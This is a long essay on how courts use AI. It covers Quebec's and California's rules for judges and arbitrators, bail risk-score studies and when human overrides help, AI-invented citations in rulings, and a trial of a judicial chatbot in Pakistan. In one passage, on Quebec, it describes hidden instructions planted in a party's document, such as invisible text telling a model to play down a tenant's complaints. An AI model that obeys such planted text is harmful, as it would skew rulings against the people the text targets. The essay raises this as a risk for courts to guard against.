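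Defenders of machine judges often say that people have a right only to a better decision, whether from a human or a machine. Cox objects that this assumes the designers know what "better" means. Building a machine usually means fixing its objective in advance, which can leave no room for doubt about that objective. Cox argues that simply picking an objective ignores what is at stake if it is wrong. A machine built on the view that the law forbids exceptions would refuse a late appeal, however much harm the refusal would do if that view were wrong.

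Picking one objective also violates dominance, the principle that an option should be chosen if it is better on one plausible view and no worse on the others. If two possible orders are equally good on the strict view but one is much better on the lenient view, a judge should choose that one. A machine designed around only the strict view might choose either.

The objection fits risk scores well, because their designers choose one outcome to predict. It fits language models less well, because a model can set out several views of the law and what is at stake under each. The judge would still have to decide how much weight to give each view.

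### Where Quebec's courts draw the line

Quebec's courts announced joint guidelines on judges' use of generative AI on 4 September 2026, some months after a newspaper reported that a Quebec judgment cited non-existent cases. Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* calls judging an exclusively human act. The guidelines are recommendations, and the courts wrote them for a period in which they have no approved generative AI tool of their own. Under strict conditions, judges may consider using AI to:

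- correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, except draft judgments
- do administrative tasks unrelated to judicial reasoning
- arrange facts they have already identified into a chronology
- produce a strictly descriptive summary of testimony or a document
- find information within a specific document.

The courts advise judges not to use AI for legal reasoning, analysing the facts, weighing evidence and credibility, or deciding the outcome. AI should not write any part of the analysis or orders in a ruling. Judges should also not use it to look for outside information that could affect the decision unless the parties have had a chance to debate that information.

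When judges use AI for the permitted purposes, they must check everything the tool produces against the source, such as the recording of a hearing, and should not enter draft judgments or notes on pending cases into it. They also have to screen documents from the parties, because a file can contain hidden instructions to the tool. For example, a landlord's statement could include invisible text instructing the model to play down the tenant's complaints. The courts acknowledge that these checks may take as much time as the tool saves.

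The result in Quebec differs from a strict division of labour between judges and AI. Judges there should not submit recordings to transcription tools until the courts have evaluated one, although transcription is among the easiest tasks to separate from judging. But they may use AI summaries, where the machine's work is much harder to separate from their own.

Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer who works on making legal rules easier to use, agrees that judges should not delegate decisions but considers the guidelines unworkable. In Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026), he asks what remains once judges have excluded their notes, the parties' documents and confidential information. His complaint has some support: according to the guidelines' own questionnaire for judges, very little material from a judge's deliberations falls outside the protected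 categories.

Such narrow permission could also lead judges back to private chatbots, where nobody can check whether they follow the guidelines. The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) reports that several of the court's judges were already using AI tools personally in 2024, without institutional oversight. The court ran its own supervised pilot in response.

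Shniger also thinks neutral summaries waste AI's main strength, which is pointing out inconsistencies. A defender of the guidelines could answer that deciding which inconsistencies in a witness's account deserve attention is already part of assessing credibility.

### California's rule for arbitrators

California has enacted a ban on delegating decisions to AI, but it applies to arbitrators, not judges. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 574, on 30 September 2026. Its text, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), forbids an arbitrator to delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to a generative AI tool. Arbitrators also may not rely on AI-generated information from outside the record unless they first tell the parties and, as far as practical, let them comment. The law should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for California bills signed in 2026.

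For judges, SB 574 only requires the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, to publicly revisit its standard on generative AI and revise it if necessary. That standard already advises judges to take reasonable steps to verify AI material and consider disclosing its use in content for the public. An earlier version of the bill would have made judges disclose whether they or their staff had relied on generative AI for a ruling. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded an agreement to drop this duty in July. The final law does not bar judges from delegating decisions, although the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, described the version the state senate passed in January as doing so.

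The AI Arbitrator will test what the ban means. The American Arbitration Association, which opposed the bill, estimates that the tool shortens a low-budget construction case without live witnesses from 60–75 days to 30–45 days. A human arbitrator reviews and signs each award, which is the kind of shared work that supporters of separation object to. The Daily Journal predicted that an earlier draft of the bill would make the tool "virtually unusable".

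The enacted ban, read literally, has the same effect, because the software has already weighed the evidence by the time the arbitrator sees a draft. Legislators removed a separate ban on letting AI replace an arbitrator's independent analysis, and the association could point to that. The removal may change little, though, because the committee had regarded such extra wording as mostly synonyms for "delegate".

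The law is strictest where people have the most choice. Parties to a construction dispute can choose whether to use the AI Arbitrator, but a tenant facing eviction has no say in whether the judge uses AI.

### Where judging begins

A summary of a 90-minute testimony omits most of what the witness said. Choosing what to omit involves deciding what matters, so software that writes the summary has arguably begun to judge the case before the judge starts reading. The same is true of a search tool that ranks its results. If this kind of selection counts as judging, keeping AI out of judging would rule out nearly every tool that saves a judge time.

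Courts and judges disagree about which tasks AI should be kept out of. The R Street Institute describes two American federal judges who use AI fairly freely. Allison Goddard searches case records with it throughout the day, and Xavier Rodriguez has it summarise testimony and draft questions for hearings, but neither uses it for decisions such as bail and custody. The National Center for State Courts, which advises American courts, rates drafting opinions as only a "moderate" risk that calls for active checks of accuracy. Quebec's courts advise against letting AI draft any of the analysis.

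Quebec's guidelines are meant to solve the problem by distinguishing descriptive from normative selection. Descriptive selection reproduces what somebody said or wrote, and in what order, so that a reader can check it against the source. Normative selection determines what is relevant, decisive or credible, and only the judge may do that. The distinction works for what a summary contains but not for what it leaves out.

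A more workable test is whether the judge chose the criterion for selection. In a dispute over a late delivery, a judge could ask the software for every passage in which a witness mentions a date. The judge has then decided what matters, the software only searches for it, and the court can measure how many passages the software misses. A request to summarise the important parts leaves that choice to the software, and people may disagree about which parts it should have included. Quebec's courts already apply this test to chronologies, which may include only facts that the judge has identified.

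Human helpers also choose what to include, but when a lawyer leaves out an awkward fact, the other side can supply it. A court could let the parties correct omissions in an AI summary by showing it to them before the judge relies on it.

The test has a gap, because judges cannot ask for something they do not know to look for. Somebody has to read or hear all the evidence itself at least once. The judge has usually heard the testimony in court, so a later summary only helps them remember it. But perhaps nobody on the court has read the whole of a 3,000-page file. In that case, supporters of separation would want the court to admit that it has delegated the reading, and to test the summariser as strictly as a tool whose work no judge will check.

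## The view that judges should override less, and the evidence from risk scores

Research on bail suggests almost the opposite of separation, which would keep AI away from judges' decisions. Whether a judge should release a defendant before trial depends largely on whether the person will return to court and avoid a new arrest. If a risk score predicts this better than judges do, a judge who overrides it will usually make the decision worse. In that case, courts should limit overrides instead of treating them as a safeguard.

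### What the bail simulations found

Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), summarised in a review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, provide the best-known support for this view. They trained a machine-learning model on past bail cases and compared its choices with those of the judges, who by law could consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. In the simulation, the model's choices could have cut crime (here mostly failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% with no more crime.

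The judges had the most trouble with the riskiest defendants. They released people with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a predicted risk of 48%. The additional people jailed by stricter judges came from the whole range of risk, rather than being the next-riskiest. The current charge seems to have misled the judges. They tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge, and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious.

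A second model, trained to imitate the judges' decisions instead of predicting crime, also reduced crime more than the judges did. This model leaves out both the unrecorded facts of a case and the noise in the judge's thinking. Since its decisions were better than the judges', the noise probably did more harm than the unrecorded facts did good.

Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want, and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes when they predict defendants' misconduct. Letting a model decide only the cases where judges made such mistakes led to better outcomes than leaving every case to judges. When the model decided every case, whether outcomes improved depended on how one weighs needless detention against misconduct. These findings support limiting some overrides more than banning them all.

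### Nobody sees what jailed defendants would have done

All such estimates involve guessing whether detained defendants would have missed court or reoffended if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the judge's decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

Suppose 100 defendants have the same risk score. The judge jails 40 of them, and 12 of the other 60 (20%) miss court. The court's records can't show how many of the 40 would have missed court if released. If the rate would have been the same 20%, the number is 8, and the judge added nothing to the score. But if the judge jailed them because their files mentioned plans to leave the country, the number might be 25, and the judge added a great deal.

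Random assignment of cases to judges offers a partial solution. Suppose two judges each receive 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 20 miss court, and the strict judge releases 70, of whom 12 miss court. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would, then about 8 of the 20 people whom only the strict judge would jail, or 40%, would miss court if released. We still can't tell how many of the 10 people whom even the lenient judge jails would miss court, so Kleinberg and colleagues had to try several assumptions about such defendants.

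### When an override helps

In a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to release or detain, overriding a wrong output automatically produces the right one. Let a be the share of cases in which the tool is right, f the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides, and h the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides. Then:

accuracy after review = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h

The first term counts the right outputs that the reviewer leaves alone, and the second counts the wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. Review improves on the tool only under the condition already given for AI drafts, which can be rewritten as a ratio:

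h / f > a / (1 − a)

The left side measures how discerning the reviewer is, and the right side is the odds that the tool is correct. The table shows one reviewer using four tools of increasing quality. With each tool, the reviewer overrides 10% of correct outputs and 60% of wrong ones, a ratio of 6.

| Tool is right in | Ratio h/f needed | Accuracy after review | Overrides per 1,000 cases | Share of overrides that are correct |
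|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 81% | 250 | 72% |
| 80% | 4 | 84% | 200 | 60% |
| 90% | 9 | 87% | 150 | 40% |
| 95% | 19 | 88.5% | 125 | 24% |

The reviewer raises the weakest tool's accuracy by 11 percentage points and lowers the best tool's by 6.5. The benefit disappears once the tool is right in about 86% of cases, so better tools need more discerning reviewers. Reviewers may not notice when they have passed this point. With the best tool, this reviewer overrides only half as often as with the weakest and may feel restrained, but three in four of those overrides are mistakes. A reviewer who overrides at random has a ratio of 1 and lowers the accuracy of any tool that is right more than half the time.

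Current risk scores are far below 95% accurate, but judges have less room to improve on them than that suggests, because no one could predict some of the errors. If 100 defendants each have a 20% risk of missing court, a recommendation to release them all will be wrong about 20 times, and perhaps nothing in the files distinguishes those 20 people from the rest. A judge can identify them only with relevant information that the tool lacks. The formula also treats a needless detention and a missed hearing as equally bad, which many judges would dispute.

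### Most judges' overrides made bail decisions worse

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who already had a risk tool. The data cover 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The tool gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for everyone with the top score for a new arrest, about 16% of cases.

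The setting suits the question unusually well. Judges could lawfully consider only the risk of misconduct, and they generally decided from a written report before a video hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes. The report contained the scores and facts that the tool did not use, such as homelessness, so the researchers could see most of what the judges saw.

The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. They released 54% of the defendants whom the tool recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing. Because the tool recommended release far more often than detention, harsh overrides still slightly outnumbered lenient ones, with roughly 100 in every 1,000 cases compared with about 85.

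To separate skill from leniency, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's misconduct rate with the rate the tool would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Under this method, a judge does not count as mistaken for preferring to release more people. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool and the other 10% did better, a split that Angelova and colleagues also report in the later journal version. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

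From the outside, the good and the poor judges looked much alike. They overrode the tool at similar rates and for similar defendants, and had similar politics and years of experience, though the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. What separated them was how they used the facts the tool ignored:

- The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to aggravating factors, which predict a good deal.
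- After hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release, the weaker judges detained more low-risk people.
- In a survey, the weaker judges gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race when setting bail. The better ones gave more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

The figures depend on how the researchers estimated what detained defendants would have done if released. Without the random assignment of cases, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes that all detained defendants would have behaved well or that all would have misbehaved. The main finding held under several other estimation methods, and for missed hearings and new arrests separately. The conclusion that most judges did worse is therefore better supported than the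 figure of 90%.

### How a court could limit overrides

A cap on the number of overrides would be crude, because the better judges override as often as the weaker ones. To restrict only the weaker judges, a court would first have to identify them, which would be difficult. The judges in the city averaged about 600 cases and 110 overrides each, and the researchers still needed elaborate statistics to compare them. Ranking judges by results and removing powers from the lowest-ranked would also endanger judicial independence.

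Another option is to allow an override only if the judge names a relevant fact that the tool did not use. This would stop a judge from counting an old arrest twice, once in the score and once in the override. But a weaker judge could still name the out-of-state address, so the court would need a list of facts that do predict misconduct. The city's pretrial officers already work under a similar rule, which lets them recommend departing from the tool only in specific situations and with a supervisor's approval. They did so in about 8% of cases, almost always in favour of detention, so a list drawn up by cautious officials could permit mainly harsh overrides.

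A court could also restrict overrides in only one direction. Judges could still release someone against the tool's advice, but would need a colleague's agreement to detain someone it recommended releasing. This would add a check before a person loses their liberty, but it would not reduce mistaken releases, and the second judge might share the first one's bad habits.

Making the scores fully binding would also meet legal obstacles. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard its output, and *Loomis* forbids Wisconsin judges to let a score determine whether an offender goes to prison. Angelova and colleagues think the right amount of discretion depends on the skill of the people who exercise it.

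### A randomised trial with one main decision-maker

The first field experiment to randomize whether a judge sees a risk score took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) describe its design in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*. Court staff gave the judicial officer, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer a printout only if the case number was even. The printout showed the defendant's PSA scores, the facts behind them and a recommendation of either cash bail or a "signature bond", under which the defendant signs a promise to return and pays nothing. A typical hearing took three to seven minutes.

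The risk-score printout barely changed the overall pattern of decisions. In the 1,891 cases reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), 74.8% of defendants received a signature bond without the printout and 74.4% with it. But tentative evidence suggests that the printout made decisions more lenient for women, whatever their risk, and stricter for risky men.

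Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a slightly updated version of the same data, covering about 40% of the cases in the trial. They counted two kinds of error: cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested again, and a signature bond for someone who was. The printout had no significant effect on the rate of either. They could measure this despite the selective labels problem because random assignment made the two groups of defendants similar. For example, if the printout led to more signature bonds for people who were not arrested again, it must have prevented the same number of needless cash bail orders.

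One court commissioner, Jason Hanson, conducted the "overwhelming majority" of the hearings, according to Greiner and colleagues, although the published papers refer to "judges" in general. The trial therefore shows fairly precisely how one man used one tool, but it is a weak guide to other judges, especially since the 62 judges in the mid-Atlantic city differed so much in skill.

Hanson called the PSA "the best tool I have" and believed it improved his decisions. Before the results were known, he said he would be "astonished" if it turned out to have no effect. But he paid little attention to the flag for violent crime and even less to the overall recommendation, because he doubted the evidence behind them. He also thought he had learned from experience to guess some of the scores when he had no printout. If he was right, the two groups of cases became more alike, and the trial may have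 understated the tool's effect.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. The printout did change decisions in some groups. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the printout was available and 58% when it was not. Yet across all defendants, 28% of those with a printout committed a new offence, compared with 27% of those without one, and this difference is probably due to chance. Missed hearings, violent offences, days in jail and racial fairness did not change significantly either.

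Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may have sorted defendants poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low ones. Bail may also have made little difference, because only about 5% of defendants would misbehave under a signature bond but not under bail. If so, neither perfect predictions nor a rule on overrides could have improved the results much.

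### Why the two bail studies disagree

Fewer overrides would probably have made matters worse in Dane County. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that always following the PSA recommendations would have produced more needless cash bail than the human decisions did. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, shows that the gap arose in cases where the judge set a signature bond but the tool would have recommended cash bail, which made up 20.7% of the cases without a printout.

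How much this matters depends on how bad one kind of error is compared with the other. The human decisions were clearly preferable if one needless bail order is at least 1.78 times as bad as one release that ends in a new arrest. At lower ratios the data did not show which was better, and the tool was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried. The best simple rule they found for when to show the recommendation was to show it only for defendants with high scores and the violence flag, which would have reduced errors by about one percentage point.

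The same paper tested Llama 3, an older open-weight language model, and found that it too was harsher than the human. Since the model saw only the PSA's inputs and is far weaker than today's leading models, this result is weak evidence of what a current model could do with the whole file.

The contrast with the mid-Atlantic city has at least two causes. First, the city developed its tool locally and tested it on its own defendants, whereas the PSA is a national instrument that seems to have worked poorly in Dane County. Second, the studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant and asked whether judges or the tool ranked defendants better. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the tool's actual recommendations, which depended on the local threshold for cash bail. A tool that ranks defendants well but has too low a threshold will look bad in the second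 comparison but not in the first. A court can fix this by moving the threshold, without giving judges any more or less freedom.

### Overrides that have nothing to do with prediction

A judge may also accept a tool's prediction but have a good reason to depart from its recommendation. In the early 2000s, Virginia introduced risk scores at sentencing, partly to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations to keep these offenders out.

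The scores still had some influence. Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders just below the cutoff for a lenient recommendation with offenders just above it, who were almost identical apart from the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Low-risk offenders received shorter sentences and high-risk offenders longer ones, but reoffending did not clearly fall. The judges also seemed to use the scores less over time. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) again report no detectable gains in public safety and no reduction in incarceration.

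Age is part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gives them higher scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young offenders less to blame. Introducing the scores raised young offenders' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders. The increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. A judge who spares a 19-year-old with a high score may accept the prediction and still think the offender doesn't deserve prison.

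Limiting overrides would have prevented such judgments. The case for limits is therefore much stronger where the law confines the judge to predicting misconduct, as in the mid-Atlantic city, than at sentencing, where punishment and blame also matter. But even in bail cases, judges may consider more than the risk of misconduct. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that judges are reluctant to jail young people before trial too. If so, Kleinberg and colleagues mistook some deliberate leniency for error and overstated the possible gains from using an algorithm.

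Other overrides in Virginia are harder to defend. Judges were more likely to be lenient to white defendants with high scores than to black defendants with the same scores. This suggests selective adherence but does not prove it, because the judges may have known relevant facts that the researchers did not. A ban on overrides would not clearly have helped, because black defendants had higher scores on average, and the simulations tentatively suggest that full compliance would have widened the racial gap.

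### Do judges rely on scores too much?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance. They point to the high rates of override, the null result in Dane County and the declining influence of the scores in Virginia. Laboratory studies also found modest effects. In an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Green and Chen (2019) found that people with such advice predicted more accurately than people without it but significantly less accurately than the algorithm alone, which suggests that they relied on the advice too little.

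Before-and-after studies of real courts report somewhat larger effects. Viljoen and colleagues (2019) combined 22 of these studies and found that risk tools reduced the odds of incarceration to 0.63 of their former level. A court that used to lock up 50% of defendants would then lock up about 39%. However, more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the evidence as weak.

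Other research shows that recommendations can strongly influence judges. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging to judges, who could put some of the blame on it if a released defendant committed a crime. In interviews, Virginia judges similarly worried that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for the judge than jailing someone who would not have reoffended. In the mid-Atlantic city, release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention.

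These findings are compatible, because an average over all cases can hide a large effect in a few. A recommendation will not change the decision on a first-time shoplifter whom every judge would release, but it may sway a judge who is undecided. This happened in Dane County, where signature bonds hardly changed overall but fell by 13 points for defendants with a score of 5.

Agreement with a tool is also a poor measure of reliance on it. In Dane County, the commissioner's decisions matched the PSA recommendation in slightly less than 70% of cases. Most of that agreement would have occurred without the recommendation, because he did not see it in half the cases, and seeing it raised his agreement by only about 5.6 percentage points.

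Finally, a judge can trust a tool too little in some cases and too much in others. Suppose a tool is right in 70 of 100 cases, and a judge overrides 30% of its outputs more or less at random. The judge rejects 21 right outputs and follows 21 wrong ones. Accuracy falls from 70% to 58%, although the frequent overrides make the judge look independent. The coin-flip result in the mid-Atlantic city is closer to this pattern than to blind obedience or careful review.

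Dyevre and Shahvaroughi are therefore right that judges do not follow risk scores wholesale. But none of these field studies could detect automation bias, because none identified cases in which the judge had evidence that the score was wrong. An experiment could detect it by planting errors, such as a score based on someone else's arrests. It could also test for selective adherence by attaching the same wrong score to defendants who differ only in race. In Green and Chen's experiment, the algorithm's advice affected predictions about high-risk black and white defendants unequally, which gives some reason to expect a difference.

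### Rulings with no later outcome to check

The percentages in these studies do not carry over to AI drafts of legal rulings. There is no later event to check the rulings against, so a, f and h all remain unknown. Reversals on appeal also have a selective labels problem, because the parties decide which rulings a higher court will examine. If a drafting tool mostly failed people who could not afford to appeal, few of its errors would lead to reversals.

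A bail judge may know many things that a nine-factor score leaves out. A drafting model may have read the entire file, in which case the judge has fewer facts to add, mainly those from the hearing. But unlike a bare score, a draft gives reasons that the judge can check against the law. Judges could therefore be either better or worse at overriding drafts than at overriding scores.

Judges are probably more tempted to follow an AI tool when it drafts a ruling than when it gives a risk score. A judge who rejects a draft has to write the ruling, whereas a bail decision takes a few minutes whether or not the judge follows the score. Evidence that judges disregard risk scores is therefore little reason to expect them to reject drafted rulings.

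### A trial that could settle the dispute

A better bail trial would need many judges. A court could randomly assign some to work without a score, some to see a score they may freely override, and some to see a score they may override only if a colleague agrees. Randomizing by judge instead of by case would prevent the judges without scores from learning to guess them, as Hanson thought he had.

The selective labels problem would remain only when a judge detains someone whom the tool recommended releasing, because nobody can see what that person would have done if released. The court could address this by releasing a randomly chosen half of this group under supervision, excluding anyone who poses a specific threat. The random selection would never cause anyone to be detained, since judges would already have decided to detain everyone in the group.

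Researchers would compare these people with defendants who had the same scores but whom the judges released willingly. If both groups misbehaved equally often, the judges' reasons for detention added nothing to the score. If the first group misbehaved much more often, the judges had noticed a real risk that the score missed.

The trial would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between misconduct rates of 20% and 30%. Harsh overrides made up roughly 10% of cases in the mid-Atlantic city, and the court would release half of the defendants involved, so the trial would take about 5,800 cases, or about six months of that city's bail hearings. Repeating it for each of the 62 judges would take more than thirty years. A court could therefore find out fairly quickly whether overrides help on average, but not which of its judges to trust with them. It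 would also need clear legal authority and some courage, because one violent crime by a person released at random could end the trial.

A trial of drafting tools would have to measure the quality of rulings by expert opinion instead of later events. Judges could decide closed cases under three arrangements: alone, with a model's draft they may freely revise, and with a draft in which they may correct only factual errors and citations. A panel of experienced judges would then rate all the rulings, along with the model's unrevised drafts, without knowing how each was produced. The panel members would first have to rate some of the same rulings independently, because if they often disagreed, their ratings could not show a modest difference between the arrangements. If they agreed well enough and rated the freely revised drafts below the unrevised ones, the case for overriding less would extend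 from predictions to legal rulings.

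## What training changes when judges use generative AI

Courts have issued rulings without correcting errors that appear to come from generative AI. Better training is an obvious remedy, and a large experiment in Pakistan has tested one form of it. Judges who received the training used AI much more than other judges, but the experiment did not test whether they were better at noticing AI's mistakes.

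### Rulings that skipped review

Two US federal judges withdrew faulty rulings in 2025 and, after questions from Senator Charles Grassley, explained the errors in letters that October. In New Jersey, a law school intern working for Judge Julien Neals had used ChatGPT for research on a securities lawsuit. According to MeriTalk, the decision quoted words that did not appear in the cases it cited, misstated the outcomes of those cases and attributed statements to the defendants that they denied making. In Mississippi, a law clerk working for Judge Henry Wingate had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft an opinion that named people who were not parties, misquoted a statute and referred to declarations by four people with no connection to the case.

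Neither Judge Neals's ruling nor Judge Wingate's went through the chambers' usual review before release, TribLive reported. Neals blamed human error, and Wingate said an early draft had gone onto the public record by mistake. Litigants caught the errors in both cases, according to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. Both judges had signed their rulings, so their signatures did not prove that anyone had checked the text.

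Training only the judges would not have reached the people who used the tools, and prohibiting the tools was not enough either. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Judge Wingate's office had no rules on generative AI, while Judge Neals's policy prohibited it but an intern used it anyway without telling anyone. Wingate now requires an independent review of every draft and a printout to verify each cited case, according to Broadband Breakfast's *As Judges Admit AI Drafted Faulty Orders, Sen. Grassley Demands Oversight*.

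In March 2026 the newspaper La Presse reported on a Quebec Superior Court judgment of more than $120 million in a commercial fraud case. The defendants have appealed, alleging that the judgment cites Supreme Court of Canada decisions that do not exist. National's *Where's the source for this?* notes that nobody has confirmed whether AI was used, or by whom. If the allegation is true, nobody looked up the cases before the court released the judgment. The losing side raised the issue, as it did in the South African case *FJL v TGO*.

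False citations in the parties' filings often come to light earlier than those in judges' decisions, because the other side has a reason to look for them. In a 2024 family case before Justice David Masuhara of British Columbia, the opposing lawyer found that two cited cases were invented, and the lawyer who had cited them withdrew them. No opposing lawyer reads a judge's draft, so someone in chambers has to check its citations.

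### The trial in Pakistan

In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) report a trial of JudgeGPT, a chatbot they developed with Pakistan's Federal Judicial Academy. It combines OpenAI's GPT-4 models with a collection of 129,235 Pakistani rulings and statutes. When a judge asks a question, the software picks the ten passages that best match the question's keywords and adds them to it. The model then writes an answer with footnotes that the judge can open to read the passages.

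The trial covered 1,559 trial judges from 118 district courts, about half of the country's trial judges. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups:

- 1,197 judges received JudgeGPT and targeted training in how to use it.
- 180 judges received JudgeGPT and a generic course on technology and law.
- 182 judges received only the generic course.

The groups differ so much in size because the academy wanted more judges to have the targeted training. Comparing the two groups that had JudgeGPT isolates the effect of that training, and comparing the two that took the generic course isolates the effect of having the tool.

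The targeted training consisted of six 90-minute online evening lectures over three weeks, with home assignments and a final project. Judges practised legal research, summarising and drafting with JudgeGPT. They learned that it can be biased and can invent citations, saw examples of helpful and problematic answers, and practised checking answers against the sources. The generic course covered legal research tools, machine learning and AI bias, but not how to use JudgeGPT.

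### Trained judges used the tool far more

Judges with targeted training logged in about 56 times on average and sent about 212 prompts, while those who took the generic course logged in about 10 times and sent about 25. These totals probably exaggerate the gap, because many judges in the targeted group had received the tool up to 11 months earlier. Forty weeks after getting access, the targeted group had logged in nearly 60 times and sent more than 200 prompts, while the generic group had logged in about 20 times and sent fewer than 50.

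The effect on judges' overall use of generative AI is less certain. In a survey about three months after the courses, 55% of the judges without JudgeGPT said they used generative AI at least once or twice a week. The figure was about 13 percentage points higher for judges with the tool and targeted training (95% confidence interval roughly 3 to 23 points). But most of that increase came from the judges who trained first, in early 2024. Among those who trained in early 2025, at the same time as the two comparison groups, the difference was about 8 points, plus or minus 13, so it could be zero.

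Before the trial, only about a quarter of the judges were familiar with large language models. By the time of the survey, 55% of those without the official tool were regularly using another, presumably a public chatbot. A court that trains only the judges with official accounts will therefore miss many of those who use AI.

### More cases decided, but with doubts about the size

Pakistan publishes the number of cases decided in each district but not by each judge, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by the share of judges who had received JudgeGPT and targeted training in March 2024. They estimate that a district where 20% of judges had received both resolved 1,848 more cases in 2024, or 6.3% of the average of about 29,200. The standard error implies a range of about 1,600 to 2,100 cases.

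That range is probably too narrow. The study's summary statistics list the share of trained judges in a district as 1.68 on average and 48 at most, although a share cannot exceed 1. This may be a mistake in the table, but if the same figures went into the main analysis, a few districts with wrong data could have distorted the result. A calculation using the number of trained judges instead of their share also found an increase, but it just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance when all the controls were included.

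The estimate also cannot separate the effects of training and the tool, because the court statistics end in 2024 and the judges who had JudgeGPT but only the generic course did not start until 2025.

Trained judges did not report spending more time on legal research or administration. If they decided more cases in the same hours, they spent less time per case. They may have spent less time typing and rephrasing, or less time checking, and the trial provides no way to tell which.

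### How the trial measured the quality of rulings

One measure was the appeal rate, which averages about 19 appeals per 1,000 resolved cases. In a district where 20% of the judges had the training, it fell by an estimated 0.17 appeals per 1,000 cases, which is too small to matter and may be due to chance. The rate covers appeals within the trial-court system. Reversals by higher courts will take years to appear in the statistics, and litigants will not appeal over an error they never notice.

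The other main measure was the text of about 4,000 rulings that judges submitted from before and after their course. A language model, GPT-5-mini, compared each judge's earlier and later rulings for clarity, presentation of the facts and legal reasoning. It rated the later ruling higher in 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training and in 42% for judges without JudgeGPT. The analysis covers only 259 judges, and the 17-point difference has a margin of error of about 17 points either way. Under a more cautious statistical test, the results are compatible with JudgeGPT having no effect.

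To check the model's ratings, two Pakistani lawyers compared 90 pairs of rulings without knowing which came first. Excluding ties, they agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the model 71% of the time, so the model was roughly as reliable as a second lawyer. But the lawyers saw only the rulings, so they might not have noticed if a clear, well organised and persuasive ruling overlooked a tenant's best argument.

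The results for untrained users are even less certain. In an appendix on ethics, Mehmood and colleagues warn that access to AI without targeted training may lower the quality of rulings. Their estimate for that group is positive, but far too imprecise to show whether access helps or harms.

### How the trial measured delegation

The researchers also sorted the judges' prompts by how much of the work the judge handed over. Nearly 60% asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had already made the legal decision and wanted the tool to write, edit or format something. Another fifth were "substantive AI delegation", in which the judge asked the tool to assess the right outcome, supply the reasoning or write an order with little guidance. One judge described two brothers' dispute over their late father's business and asked, "what should be the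 fate of case?"

Targeted training led judges to use JudgeGPT more for improving their own text and summarising documents. They asked it fewer open legal questions, which the course had described as especially likely to produce invented answers. They also seem to have asked more often for help with decisions they had already made. Mehmood and colleagues chart the effect on substantive delegation but do not report its size in the text, so it is hard to say how much training reduced such delegation, if at all.

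Trained judges used the tool so much more that they could have delegated more in total even if substantive delegation made up a smaller share of their prompts. Suppose that share was a fifth in both groups. After 40 weeks, a trained judge who wrote 200 prompts would have made 40 such requests, and a judge who took the generic course and wrote 50 prompts would have made 10. Training would have to cut the share from 20% to 5% to bring the trained judge down to 10.

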